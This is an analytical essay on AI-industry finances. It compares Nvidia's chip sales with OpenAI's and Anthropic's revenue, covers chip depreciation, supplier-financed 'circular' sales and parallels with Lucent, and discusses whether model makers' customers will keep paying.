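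Memory makers have since gained at Nvidia's expense. In August, Nvidia described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and warned that prices would rise further. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, then to recover slightly once its own price increases take effect. On forecast sales of $130 billion, a drop of about three percentage points moves roughly $4 billion from Nvidia to its suppliers in one quarter.

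Adding all these companies' revenues together to get total AI spending would count much of the money more than once. Suppose a cloud company pays Nvidia $100 for a server. To make it, Nvidia pays a memory maker $15 and TSMC $10, and TSMC spends $2 of its $10 on machines from ASML. The four suppliers' revenues add up to $127, although the cloud company spent only $100.

| | Revenue | Paid to another supplier in the table | Revenue kept |
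|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $100 | $25 | $75 |
| Memory maker | $15 | none | $15 |
| TSMC | $10 | $2 | $8 |
| ASML | $2 | none | $2 |
| **Total** | **$127** | **$27** | **$100** |

The revenues add up to $127, although the cloud company spent only $100. Adding up only what each company keeps, as in the last column, avoids this double counting, as does counting only the final sale of equipment to the company that will run it.

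With the second method, Broadcom's and AMD's AI sales can be added to Nvidia's, because a cloud company that buys an AMD chip is paying AMD instead of Nvidia. Adding TSMC's and the memory makers' sales would count the same money twice, because the prices of the finished chips already include them. With Broadcom and AMD included, the 2025 total is about $253 billion. The figure is rough because it includes some processors unrelated to AI and leaves out most of what Amazon spends on Trainium.

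The same care is necessary on the customers' side, where a start-up's revenue can include money that it passes on to Anthropic.

### The ratio since 2023

The table shows Nvidia's revenue divided by the combined recognised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Amounts are in billions of dollars. Each Nvidia year ends in the following January, and each Nvidia quarter ends in the month after the model makers' quarter ends.

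| Period | Nvidia | OpenAI and Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60.9 | about 1 | about 60 |
| 2024 | 130.5 | about 4.1 | about 32 |
| 2025 | 215.9 | about 17.6 | about 12 |
| First quarter 2026 | 81.6 | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 96.2 | 18.3 | 5.3 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 115.8 | 27.0 | 4.3 |

The early ratios are rough because OpenAI's 2023 revenue is an estimate and its 2024 revenue, about $3.7 billion, comes from press reports. Even a large error in either figure would leave the ratio far above its present level. The model makers had barely started selling in those years, while Nvidia was already supplying chips for the data centres they would need.

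Nvidia's fiscal years can cause a much bigger mistake. Nvidia calls the quarter to October 2026 the third quarter of fiscal 2027. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* covers that quarter but labels it by calendar year. Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) is about the quarter to October 2025, when revenue was $57.0 billion. Comparing that figure with the model makers' sales for the third quarter of 2026 gives a ratio of 2.1, half the true one.

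The ratio of 4.3 is slightly too high because Nvidia's quarter ended 25 days after the model makers' quarter, and Nvidia's sales were growing fast. If Nvidia's sales were spread evenly within each of its quarters, it sold about $111.5 billion from July to September, which gives a ratio of 4.1. Similar corrections lower the ratios for the two earlier quarters of 2026 to 7.4 and 5.0.

Accounting choices affect the ratio more. Counting OpenAI's sales through Microsoft in full, as Anthropic counts its own partner sales, would lower the ratio from 4.3 to 3.7. Subtracting the cloud companies' share from Anthropic's revenue instead would raise it to as much as 4.9. Counting only Nvidia's data-centre sales would reduce it by another 7%. Every reasonable combination of these choices gives a ratio between 3.3 and 4.9, so none of them explains the drop from about 12 in 2025.

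The drop in the ratio has slowed, however. At their latest known sales pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would together bring in about $32.5 billion in the last quarter of 2026. Nvidia forecasts $130 billion, but over 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. That is 12% more than in the previous quarter, but only 4% more per week. Adjusted to 13 weeks, Nvidia's sales would be 3.7 times those of the two model makers, or 4.0 times if it beats its forecast by 7%, as it did last time.

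### Spreading the cost of chips over their lives

A monthly payment for Claude buys one month of use, whereas a chip can bring in rental income for years. Nvidia made the same distinction in August, when it contrasted its hardware sales, which it called "a onetime equipment purchase", with the share of rental income it hoped to collect from some neoclouds. Dividing one quarter's chip sales by one quarter's model sales therefore compares the full price of the chips with a small, early part of the income they can produce.

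A fairer comparison uses depreciation. If chips last five years, or 20 quarters, the formula is:

cost for the quarter = chip purchases over the last 20 quarters ÷ 20

The $115.8 billion that customers spent last quarter then becomes a cost of about $23 billion a year, or $5.8 billion a quarter. But customers are also still recording costs for chips they bought earlier, and they will buy more. In an invented example of how these costs build up, a group of companies doubles its chip purchases twice and then keeps them level. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the companies record a full year's share of the cost in the year they buy the chips.

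| Year | Chips bought | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 60 |
| 3 | 400 | 140 |
| 4 | 400 | 220 |
| 5 | 400 | 300 |
| 6 | 400 | 360 |
| 7 | 400 | 400 |

In year 3, the companies buy $400 billion of chips but record a cost of only $140 billion. Their purchases then stay at $400 billion a year, but the recorded cost nearly triples over the next four years. The faster purchases grow, the lower the year's cost is relative to that year's purchases. It is 39% of purchases when they have doubled every year for five years, 72% with growth of 20% a year, and 100% with no growth. Chip buyers' profits therefore look best when their purchases are growing fastest. If that growth stops, costs keep rising and sales have to rise to cover them.

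The same calculation gives a rough cost for Nvidia's actual customers. The table below starts in February 2023, treats everything Nvidia has sold since then as AI chips with a five-year life, and assumes that each chip was put into use in the quarter it was sold. The last row uses Nvidia's forecast and the model makers' latest sales pace. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter of 2026 | Nvidia's sales since February 2023 | Cost for the quarter | OpenAI and Anthropic | Cost ÷ their revenue |
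|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 489 | 24 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| Second | 585 | 29 | 18.3 | 1.6 |
| Third | 701 | 35 | 27.0 | 1.3 |
| Fourth (expected) | 831 | 42 | 32.5 | 1.3 |

On this basis, the third-quarter ratio is 1.3 instead of 4.3. The original gap came mostly from comparing a purchase meant to last for years with three months of sales. The ratio is still above 1, even though it leaves out rival chips, buildings, electricity and staff. It also depends on chips lasting five years. If they lasted four, the cost would be 25% higher.

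The last row is less comforting because the ratio based on cost would stay where it was in the fourth quarter, even though the raw ratio would probably fall again. The cost of earlier purchases is still being added. If Nvidia's revenue then grows by 75%, its customers' cost will reach about $79 billion a quarter by January 2028, even if they order no more chips after that. To hold the ratio at 1.3, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need about $60 billion of revenue a quarter by then, nearly twice their latest pace. They have grown much faster than that over the past year, but OpenAI's sales have been flat since September.

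### Chips that serve somebody else

OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to cover that cost alone, because many of Nvidia's chips do other work, such as selecting the advertisements and posts people see on Meta's platforms, ranking search results and recommending products. On its November 2025 call, which VectorShift reproduces, Nvidia estimated that moving the large cloud companies' existing work of this kind onto its chips would provide about half of its long-term opportunity. If half of the chips now in use did such work, the other half would cost about $17.5 billion a quarter, well below the two model makers' revenue of $27 billion. But an estimate of future opportunity is a poor guide to what the chips do now, and Nvidia had an incentive to make the opportunity sound large.

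Income from this work is hard to find in company accounts. When better recommendations keep people on Instagram longer, Meta earns more from advertising, but it doesn't report how much of the increase is due to chips. The comparison also leaves out other model makers. Google and Meta use their own models in their products, and xAI, Mistral and several Chinese companies also run theirs on Nvidia's chips. These omissions make the ratio look worse than it should.

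Anthropic's use of Google's and Amazon's chips has the opposite effect. The 2025 ratio is about 12 counting Nvidia alone and about 14 with Broadcom and AMD included. If Anthropic keeps gaining customers while moving more of its work to TPUs, the Nvidia ratio will fall even if the industry as a whole still spends as much on equipment per dollar of sales as before.

Nvidia doesn't publish the data that would settle much of this. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that the company doesn't separate sales of chips for training new models from sales of chips for running existing ones. It also doesn't report how much of its equipment ends up serving OpenAI or Anthropic through a cloud company. The closest figure is an August forecast that AI labs receiving financial support from Nvidia would account for roughly a quarter of its business next year.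 That forecast excludes labs that get no such support, and any capacity the supported labs obtain without it.

### What a falling ratio can and can't prove

Between the first and third quarters of 2026, Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew by 42% and the two model makers' revenue grew by 160%. The ratio fell because sales of AI models grew very quickly, which is good evidence against the claim that companies are building data centres while demand stands still. Many of the sales that people could reasonably have doubted a year earlier, when the ratio was 12, have now come.

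The ratio would also have fallen if Nvidia's sales had collapsed. If customers had halved their orders last quarter, the ratio would have been 2.1, its lowest since the boom began. A falling ratio is therefore encouraging only when it comes from growth in the model makers' sales, so it makes sense to look at both sets of sales separately.

Shortages are also holding down the ratio. Nvidia said in August that its customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of its sales next year, but that it could supply enough for growth of only about 70%, a figure it has since raised to 75%. With more memory and factory capacity, Nvidia would sell more and the ratio would be higher, with no change in demand for AI models. The customers' forecasts may also be inflated.

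There is no safe level for the ratio to fall to. A chip's owner depends on the rent it brings in, and model makers spend only part of their revenue on rent. Anthropic spent at most 58% of its revenue that way in the third quarter, and some of that rent was for chips that Nvidia didn't make.

A lower ratio also doesn't show that customers' payments for AI fund the chip purchases. In August, Nvidia put venture-capital investment in AI at more than $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and estimated that companies spend roughly 70% of such money on computing. That would be $280 billion, almost ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned from customers in the same six months. The companies will take longer than six months to spend it, and the 70% is only Nvidia's estimate. Still, the figures suggest that much of the current demand for chips depends on investors, including Nvidia itself,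 being willing to provide more money.

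## Finding sales that suppliers have financed themselves

In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. *Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". Analysts call this circular financing, in which a seller invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer, who then buys from that seller. The seller still delivers chips and collects cash, but the sale is weaker evidence of demand than one to a customer spending its own money. It therefore matters how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from money that Nvidia provided.

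### How a supplier's money comes back as revenue

Suppose Nvidia buys new shares in a model maker. The model maker uses the cash to rent computing from a cloud company, and that contract leads the cloud company to order more chips from Nvidia. Nvidia records the order as revenue when it delivers the chips. It doesn't record the investment as a cost, because it has exchanged cash for shares and both are assets. The sale therefore raises Nvidia's revenue and profit, while the investment reduces profit only if the shares later lose value.

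A supplier can support a customer in other ways, some of which barely show in its main accounts until something goes wrong.

| What the supplier does | In its accounts at first | If the customer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Buys shares in the customer | Full revenue, and the shares as an asset | A loss on the shares |
| Lends money or waits for payment | Full revenue, and the debt as an asset | A loss on the debt |
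| Guarantees the customer's rent | Full revenue, and the guarantee mainly in a note | The supplier pays some of the rent |
| Promises to rent unsold capacity | Full revenue, and the promise in a note | The supplier pays for the capacity |
| Signs a data-centre lease to pass on | Full revenue, and the lease in a note until it starts | The supplier may be left with the lease |
| Gives the customer its own shares | Revenue minus the value of the shares | The customer earns no more shares |

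Nvidia does all of these except the last, which AMD has done for OpenAI. According to the quarterly report it filed in August (Nvidia, 2026), Nvidia gives customers longer to pay for some large orders, from 90 days to a year. It has also signed $20 billion of data-centre leases, lasting about 15 years each, that it expects to hand over to other companies.

### The same sale with and without outside buyers

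In a hypothetical example, a supplier buys $100 million of new shares in a model maker, which spends all of it on the supplier's chips. The chips cost $25 million to make, about the same proportion of the sale price as at Nvidia. In the first case, the model maker uses revenue from its customers to order another $100 million of chips the next year, and its shares keep their value. In the second, it finds no customers and its shares become worthless. The figures below are the supplier's, in millions of dollars.

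| | Customer finds buyers | Customer finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 cost of chips | −25 | −25 |
| **Year 1 profit** | **75** | **75** |
| Year 2 revenue | 100 | 0 |
| Year 2 cost of chips | −25 | 0 |
| Loss on the shares | 0 | −100 |
| **Year 2 profit** | **75** | **−100** |
| **Profit over both years** | **150** | **−25** |

The supplier's accounts for year 1 are identical in both versions, so nobody could tell from them whether the customer was healthy or hopeless. Only the model maker's own sales would show the difference.

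If the customer fails, the supplier loses only $25 million over the two years, which is what the chips cost to make, because the $100 million it lost on the shares had already come back as revenue. High margins make it cheap to finance customers. Financing them is more expensive during a shortage, when the supplier could have sold the same chips to a customer with its own money and kept a $75 million profit. The supplier's shareholders may lose far more than $25 million if they assumed that year 1 sales would continue when they valued the company.

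### What the companies have signed

Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was a letter of intent. Nvidia would have paid in ten instalments of $10 billion as OpenAI put equipment into use, with a goal of at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia's August 2026 filing lists only $25 billion of promised share purchases for all companies combined, and those depend on conditions. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, but it isn't bound to invest anything close to $100 billion.

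In July 2026, the press reported a new plan for Nvidia to support $600 billion of financing for OpenAI. *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis's website mapping these deals, points out that a month later the plan had become a signed guarantee of at most $105 billion. An OpenAI affiliate will lease data centres with about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment in Pike County, Ohio, from the developer SB Energy. If the affiliate defaults, Nvidia must cover defined portions of the rent and power bills. The guarantee grows as the developer completes each of nine phases, shrinks over each phase's 20-year lease, and ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

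In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. At Nvidia's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt for its newest system, that could bring in about $170 billion, more than the most Nvidia could have to pay under the guarantee. Nvidia doesn't expect the first phase before its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028, so the guarantee can't explain past sales, though it may help explain future ones.

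Nvidia is CoreWeave's shareholder, supplier and customer of last resort. A contract signed in September 2025 and initially valued at $6.3 billion obliges Nvidia, through 2032, to buy the capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. Nvidia has similar agreements with other neoclouds. They buy its equipment, and it commits to renting their capacity, but the commitment shrinks as other customers rent that capacity. These commitments totaled $36 billion in July 2026 and $32 billion in October. Nvidia had listed no payments due in between, so the drop may mean that other customers had rented some of the capacity.

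Lenders don't seem very reassured by the CoreWeave contract. In October, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 passed 16%, a level that usually signals distress (Minevich, 2026, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*). Nvidia also rents computing for its own research. Its commitments to rent computing for research and for a cloud service it sells more than doubled in three months, to $26.0 billion in October 2025 (Nvidia, *Q3FY26 CFO Commentary*). By July 2026, the research commitments alone were $29 billion. Nvidia presumably needs much of this computing, so it would be unfair to count it all as support for customers.

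In AMD's deal with OpenAI, by contrast, the supplier gives its own shares to the customer. In October 2025, AMD issued OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. Under the signed contract, OpenAI earns the shares in steps, only as it buys and installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches agreed targets. At $200 a share, the full warrant would be worth $32 billion.

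Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. In April 2026, when Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, Amazon invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial targets. Google agreed that month to invest $10 billion, and up to $30 billion more on similar conditions.

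Much of the investors' money in these deals is conditional, while Anthropic's own promises are largely binding. Francis counts $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases in Anthropic's amended prospectus, with about half due before the end of 2030. Even if all four investors paid the maximum, their money would cover about a tenth of that. Anthropic will have to get the rest from customers, lenders or other investors.

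### How much of Nvidia's revenue this could explain

Nvidia's balance sheet for July 26, 2026, shows $98.9 billion of shares in other companies, up from $40.0 billion six months earlier. The July total included $42.8 billion in publicly traded companies, another $5.0 billion in publicly traded companies with longer restrictions on selling the shares, and $51.2 billion in private companies and funds that finance data centres. The table, calculated from the filing, shows the change in billions of dollars.

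| | |
|---|---|
| Shares held on January 25, 2026 | 40.0 |
| Bought | +42.4 |
| Sold | −7.2 |
| Gains in value | +23.7 |
| **Shares held on July 26, 2026** | **98.9** |

The total covers all the shares Nvidia owns, whether or not the companies buy chips, though Francis describes it as Nvidia's stakes in its customers. It also includes large gains in value, so it doesn't measure the cash that could have come back as orders. The amount Nvidia spent on shares is a better starting point.

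*Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. Its revenue in that period was $293.6 billion. If the companies had immediately spent all of the money on Nvidia's products, the investments would account for 20% of its sales. The true share is probably lower. Nvidia estimates that AI companies spend about 70% of new money on computing, which would reduce the share to 14%. Some of that computing money also goes to electricity, buildings and other companies' chips, so about a tenth is a reasonable guess.

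A higher estimate would also count the promises to neoclouds. If the $36 billion of promises in July had let neoclouds buy an equal value of chips within the same nine months, those purchases would account for another 12% of sales, bringing the total to about a third when added to the full 20%. Neither estimate includes loans and investments that outsiders made only because Nvidia was involved, so the share could be higher. As a check, Nvidia forecasts that the AI labs it supports will provide about a quarter of its business next year, though that figure includes chips they could have bought without help.

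Removing between a tenth and a third of Nvidia's sales would lower last quarter's ratio of those sales to the model makers' revenue from 4.3 to between 2.9 and 3.9, because most of the financed sales are Nvidia's. Nvidia's money helps OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing, but it doesn't fund their customers' purchases. The model makers' sales to their own investors, such as Microsoft, would need a closer look. Circular financing therefore doesn't account for the growth in the model makers' sales, though it does make Nvidia's revenue more fragile than it looks.

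The estimate may also need to rise. Neoclouds have weaker finances than the largest cloud companies, and Tunguz expects Nvidia to give them more support as they account for more of its growth. Excluding the one in Ohio, Nvidia's guarantees rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion between July and October.

### Why Nvidia calls it good business

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026 that Nvidia's investments weren't circular, because it puts in a little and "a lot of money comes back". Its $58.1 billion of investments and $293.6 billion of revenue fit that description, but they don't show where the returning money came from. If it came from other investors, Nvidia would have been paid, but the chips might still have no paying users.

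Kress, the finance chief, gave a better defence in August. According to Fortune (2026), she called the investments low-risk and high-reward because demand from the partners was strong, and Nvidia says a shortage of computing limits the labs' growth. A car maker doesn't invent demand when it lends to a buyer with a steady salary, and nor does Nvidia when it helps a lab with waiting customers get chips sooner. Anthropic's revenue suggests that this has been at least partly true. Kress has since added that Nvidia studies a customer's plans and finances closely before backing a data centre.

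If AI spending fell, Nvidia would lose sales, and its shares in the companies that had stopped buying would lose value at the same time. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that this leaves Nvidia "double exposed". The International Monetary Fund made the same point in October 2026 and called it "wrong-way risk". Nvidia's customers mostly depend on one industry, so it can't spread its risk as a car maker does by lending to millions of buyers with different jobs.

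Most of Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies need no support from Nvidia, because these companies have large incomes of their own. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that Nvidia finances its own sales. Some of the cloud companies' orders, however, depend on the same model makers, so a cloud company that pays Nvidia in full may still be relying on a customer that needs new investors. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a blog post that collects warnings about AI investment, includes an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the $2.1 trillion in future business that Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon have under contract.

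### Paper gains on model makers

Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for 10% of a model maker, which values the model maker at $100 billion. A year later, new investors buy a few shares at a price that values the model maker at $150 billion. The cloud company's stake is now worth $15 billion, and it reports the extra $5 billion as profit. The cloud company has received no cash, and the model maker hasn't necessarily sold anything more.

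Companies value publicly traded shares at the market price. Private shares have no market price, so Nvidia records most of its private holdings at what it paid and changes the value when it sees a comparable sale or decides that they have lost value. A single funding round can therefore add billions to several companies' profits in the same quarter. Anthropic's rising share price produced most of its own net loss, but it increases the profits of companies that own part of Anthropic.

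In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of non-operating income, according to an analysis by Baolian Wang quoted in *Portents Of Doom*. Wang attributes this income to paper gains and calculates that it raised the total earnings of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by about 12%. Nvidia's gains on shares were $15.9 billion in the quarter to April, or 23% of its profit before tax, which is why its net income exceeded its operating income.

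Investors who treat such gains as regular earnings may pay too much for the companies that report them. Rising valuations of model makers would then raise the share prices of their investors, even if neither group's sales had grown. Conversely, if OpenAI had to sell new shares at a lower price, its investors might have to record losses.

The boost to Nvidia's net income from gains on shares can fade quickly. In its latest results, for the quarter to October, these gains fell to $1.8 billion from $7.8 billion. The $1.8 billion includes a $1 billion loss on private holdings. Operating income grew 22% from the previous quarter, but net income grew only 9%. Operating income excludes these gains and losses, but it still includes profit on chips that Nvidia helped customers to buy.

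### Lucent and Nortel

Lucent, the largest North American maker of telephone equipment in the late 1990s, lent heavily to new telecom companies so they could buy its products. Tunguz puts Lucent's financing commitments at $8.1 billion, or 24% of its 2000 revenue. Nortel, its Canadian rival, extended $3.1 billion, about a tenth of its annual sales of roughly $30 billion. Of that, $1.4 billion was outstanding. In the telecom crash that followed, 47 of the new local phone companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003.

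One of them was WinStar, to which Lucent had committed $2 billion. When WinStar ran short of cash, Lucent refused to lend it a final $90 million. WinStar filed for bankruptcy, and Lucent wrote off $700 million. In 2001 and 2002, Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad customer debts, equal to 43% of its original commitments. Across the equipment makers, 33% to 80% of the loans went unpaid. At those rates, Nortel would have lost $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion of its outstanding $1.4 billion.

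Lost sales hurt Lucent more than the bad debts did. Its annual revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002. The loans had helped customers buy equipment they couldn't afford, and when the lending stopped, many of the orders stopped too.

The table compares Lucent with Nvidia, counting Nvidia's support broadly as the shares it held in July 2026 plus its guarantees and promises to neoclouds in October. Nvidia's revenue is for the four quarters to October, and its cash from operations is the figure for the first half of the fiscal year, doubled.

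| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.6 billion | $362 billion |
| Support | $8.1 billion | $249 billion |
| Support ÷ revenue | 24% | 69% |
| Cash from operations in a year | $0.3 billion | $149 billion |
| Years of such cash to cover the support | about 27 | 1.7 |

Nvidia's support is much larger relative to its sales than Lucent's was, but Nvidia, unlike Lucent, could absorb the loss of all of it. The comparison is rough because Lucent's $8.1 billion excludes guarantees it also gave, and some of the shares Nvidia holds are in companies that aren't its customers. Without the Ohio guarantee, which has yet to take effect, Nvidia's support would equal 40% of its revenue.

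In October 2025, Tunguz calculated a similar figure for Nvidia, 67%, by counting the whole $100 billion plan for OpenAI, most of which was never binding. A year later, the shares Nvidia owns and the contracts it has signed add up to about the same percentage of its revenue, which has more than doubled.

Tunguz thought the differences from Lucent mattered more than the similarities. Nvidia's four largest customers had $451 billion of operating cash flow in 2024, whereas Lucent's borrowers were burning through cash. Microsoft and Amazon were also short of AI capacity in 2025, while much of the fibre-optic cable was unused in 2000. These are good reasons to expect smaller losses on each dollar of support, but they apply less to the neoclouds and model makers that receive most of it.

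### The inquiry into Nvidia's accounting

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is investigating Nvidia, and *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) summarises the press reports. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on November 17, 2026, reporting that the civil inquiry covers whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. Three days later, Reuters reported that enforcement staff were looking at potential accounting issues. Neither Reuters nor the *New York Times* could say which ones, and the SEC declined to comment.

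Both outlets mentioned that in 2025 Nvidia began to report revenue by the location of a customer's headquarters instead of its billing address. Singapore, through which Nvidia had booked large sales, then disappeared from the breakdown. The change concerns where Nvidia's customers are rather than who paid for their chips. It isn't public whether the SEC is looking at how customers are financed.

Lending to customers is legal if a company accounts for it properly. The SEC charged Lucent with manipulating $1.148 billion of revenue in 2000, partly through secret agreements that let distributors return equipment, not with lending to customers. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on the day of the Reuters report, but the SEC has not announced any finding against the company. One person told the *New York Times* that the Nvidia inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to civil charges.

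## Judging whether customers will keep paying

Share prices depend on sales years from now, but Anthropic's customers have promised little beyond the next few months. At the end of September 2026, the company had $13.8 billion of contracts for future service, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. At October's pace, it sells that much in about two months. The lack of longer commitments isn't alarming by itself, since supermarkets have no contracts with their shoppers. How long the sales last depends on who the customers are, whether serving them is profitable, what they gain from the models and how easily they can leave.

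### Who pays

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. About 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September. These customers brought in 74% of its revenue and spent an average of $2.2 million each. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid roughly $230 each.

OpenAI started with consumers but is also moving towards business customers. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business sales had doubled in the third quarter and made up more than half of revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The company has 100 million paying ChatGPT users. If consumers account for less than half of its $50 billion of annualised revenue, it earns an average of less than $250 a year per paying user, including advertising.

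Subscribers and businesses that pay by use carry different risks. Huxiu points out that a subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses ChatGPT more each day adds to OpenAI's costs but not to its revenue. A business that pays by use spends more with every task. In the third quarter, business users of Claude who didn't have Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who had it spent about 20 times as much. But a business's spending can drop quickly, because it can tell its programmers to use Claude less without cancelling anything.

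Anthropic's revenue has become less concentrated in its largest customers. Critics often mention that two customers bring in nearly a quarter of it, but that figure describes 2025 and comes from a draft of the prospectus, as Dina (2026) explains in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Each of the two accounted for about 12%, or $550 million, that year. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer exceeded 10%, and the five largest together made up about 25%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, down from an implied 29% or so in the first half. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, concludes that concentration isn't a major issue.

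Anthropic hasn't named the two customers. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, reports that some investors guess they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that offer models from several companies. If so, the $1.1 billion came indirectly from many programmers, who are unlikely to all lose interest at once. But the two companies behind these tools could decide which models to promote to those programmers.

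Sales to start-ups are less certain to last, because investors may be paying part of the bill. Suppose a start-up charges its customers $60 for a coding assistant and pays Anthropic $100 for the model behind it. Anthropic records $100 of revenue, but the start-up's customers have shown only that they will pay $60. If investors stop covering the difference, the start-up has to raise its price, limit use or find a cheaper model.

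Anthropic groups customers by how much they spend, so its figures don't show how much revenue comes from start-ups. But a rough calculation gives an upper limit on the share from the largest US companies. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that these customers spend less than 0.1% of their expenses on it. The 500 companies have combined revenue of roughly $20 trillion a year. Even if all of them spent 0.1% of that on Anthropic, the total would be $5 billion a quarter, or 29% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Most of the revenue must come from consumers, foreign companies, smaller businesses and start-ups, and the start-ups' share could be large.

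Anthropic may also want to lose some of its customers. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. It would lose those sales if it enforced its rules perfectly. Fried reports that some outside experts suspect many of these customers of distillation, which means querying a model a huge number of times to train another one.

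Cloud companies can depend on even fewer customers. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026), an essay by a persistent critic of AI spending, cites figures showing that OpenAI accounted for $24.1 billion of Microsoft's roughly $34 billion of AI revenue in the year to June 2026. In the next quarter, Microsoft earned about $10 billion from OpenAI, as much as OpenAI earned from all its customers. OpenAI had many other bills, so its investors were in effect paying for part of Microsoft's growth.

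### Whether a sale covers its cost

If each sale loses money, more sales increase the loss. The usual way to check is gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs. A model maker's direct costs are mainly those of running its models for customers. By Kahn's figures, these were about 15 cents per dollar of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, for a gross margin of about 85%. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the same figure.

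Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026), a financial-data company, estimated a second-quarter margin of only about 44%. Most of the difference probably comes from which computing counts as a direct cost. The table shows three versions of the calculation for the first half of 2026, with costs in billions of dollars.

| Costs included | Cost | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
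| Running models for customers | 2.4 | 85% |
| All computing, including research | 8.9 | 45% |
| All operating expenses | 17.0 | −4% |

The 85% gross margin somewhat overstates what Anthropic keeps from its sales. Nearly half of those sales went through cloud companies, and Anthropic records their share as a marketing cost, which gross margin excludes. Even if the cloud companies had received Anthropic's whole budget for sales, marketing and partnerships, the margin would still be about 66%. Anthropic therefore earns money on a typical sale, though some heavy users on flat subscriptions may cost more to serve than they pay.

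Training a new model costs the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so the training cost doesn't affect whether one more customer adds money. But it matters a great deal to whether Anthropic can last, because most of the company's revenue comes from its newest models.

Suppose a company spends $2 billion training a model that brings in $6 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run. The model makes a profit of $3 billion. But that same year the company spends $6 billion training a successor, so its accounts show a loss of $1 billion. The company can report a loss every year even if every model pays for itself, as long as each one costs much more than the last. If the successor then brings in only $4 billion, the company won't recover the $6 billion it spent on training.

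Anthropic seems to have earned back what it spent on computing for its recent models. In the first half of 2026, it spent about $6.5 billion on computing that didn't serve customers. Models released in the previous six months brought in roughly $14 billion in the third quarter. After the cost of running them, that leaves $11.5 billion if the margin is 85%, or $8 billion if it is 60%. This comparison ignores salaries and marketing, and some of the training may have taken place in other periods. Anthropic also spent a larger share of its revenue on computing in the third quarter than in the second.

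OpenAI's margin is harder to judge because it publishes no accounts. Its adjusted operating loss, which excludes the cost of shares given to staff, rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Revenue grew faster than the loss, so the loss per dollar of sales fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. But the added revenue didn't cover the added costs, as quarterly revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion. Those costs include research, so OpenAI may well earn money on each sale.

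### Whether customers gain

Customers who gain nothing from a model will presumably stop paying for it eventually. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August 2026 by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. Managers answered for their own companies, and there was no comparison group to show what profits would have been without AI. The effects they reported could also be very small.

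*Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a *Fortune* article from December 2026, cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that only a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% of firms in computing and publishing do. The survey counts businesses, most of which are small, so a bakery that writes menus with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has rebuilt its software with Claude. Although the survey is a good measure of how widely AI has spread, it is a poor guide to how much customers will spend.

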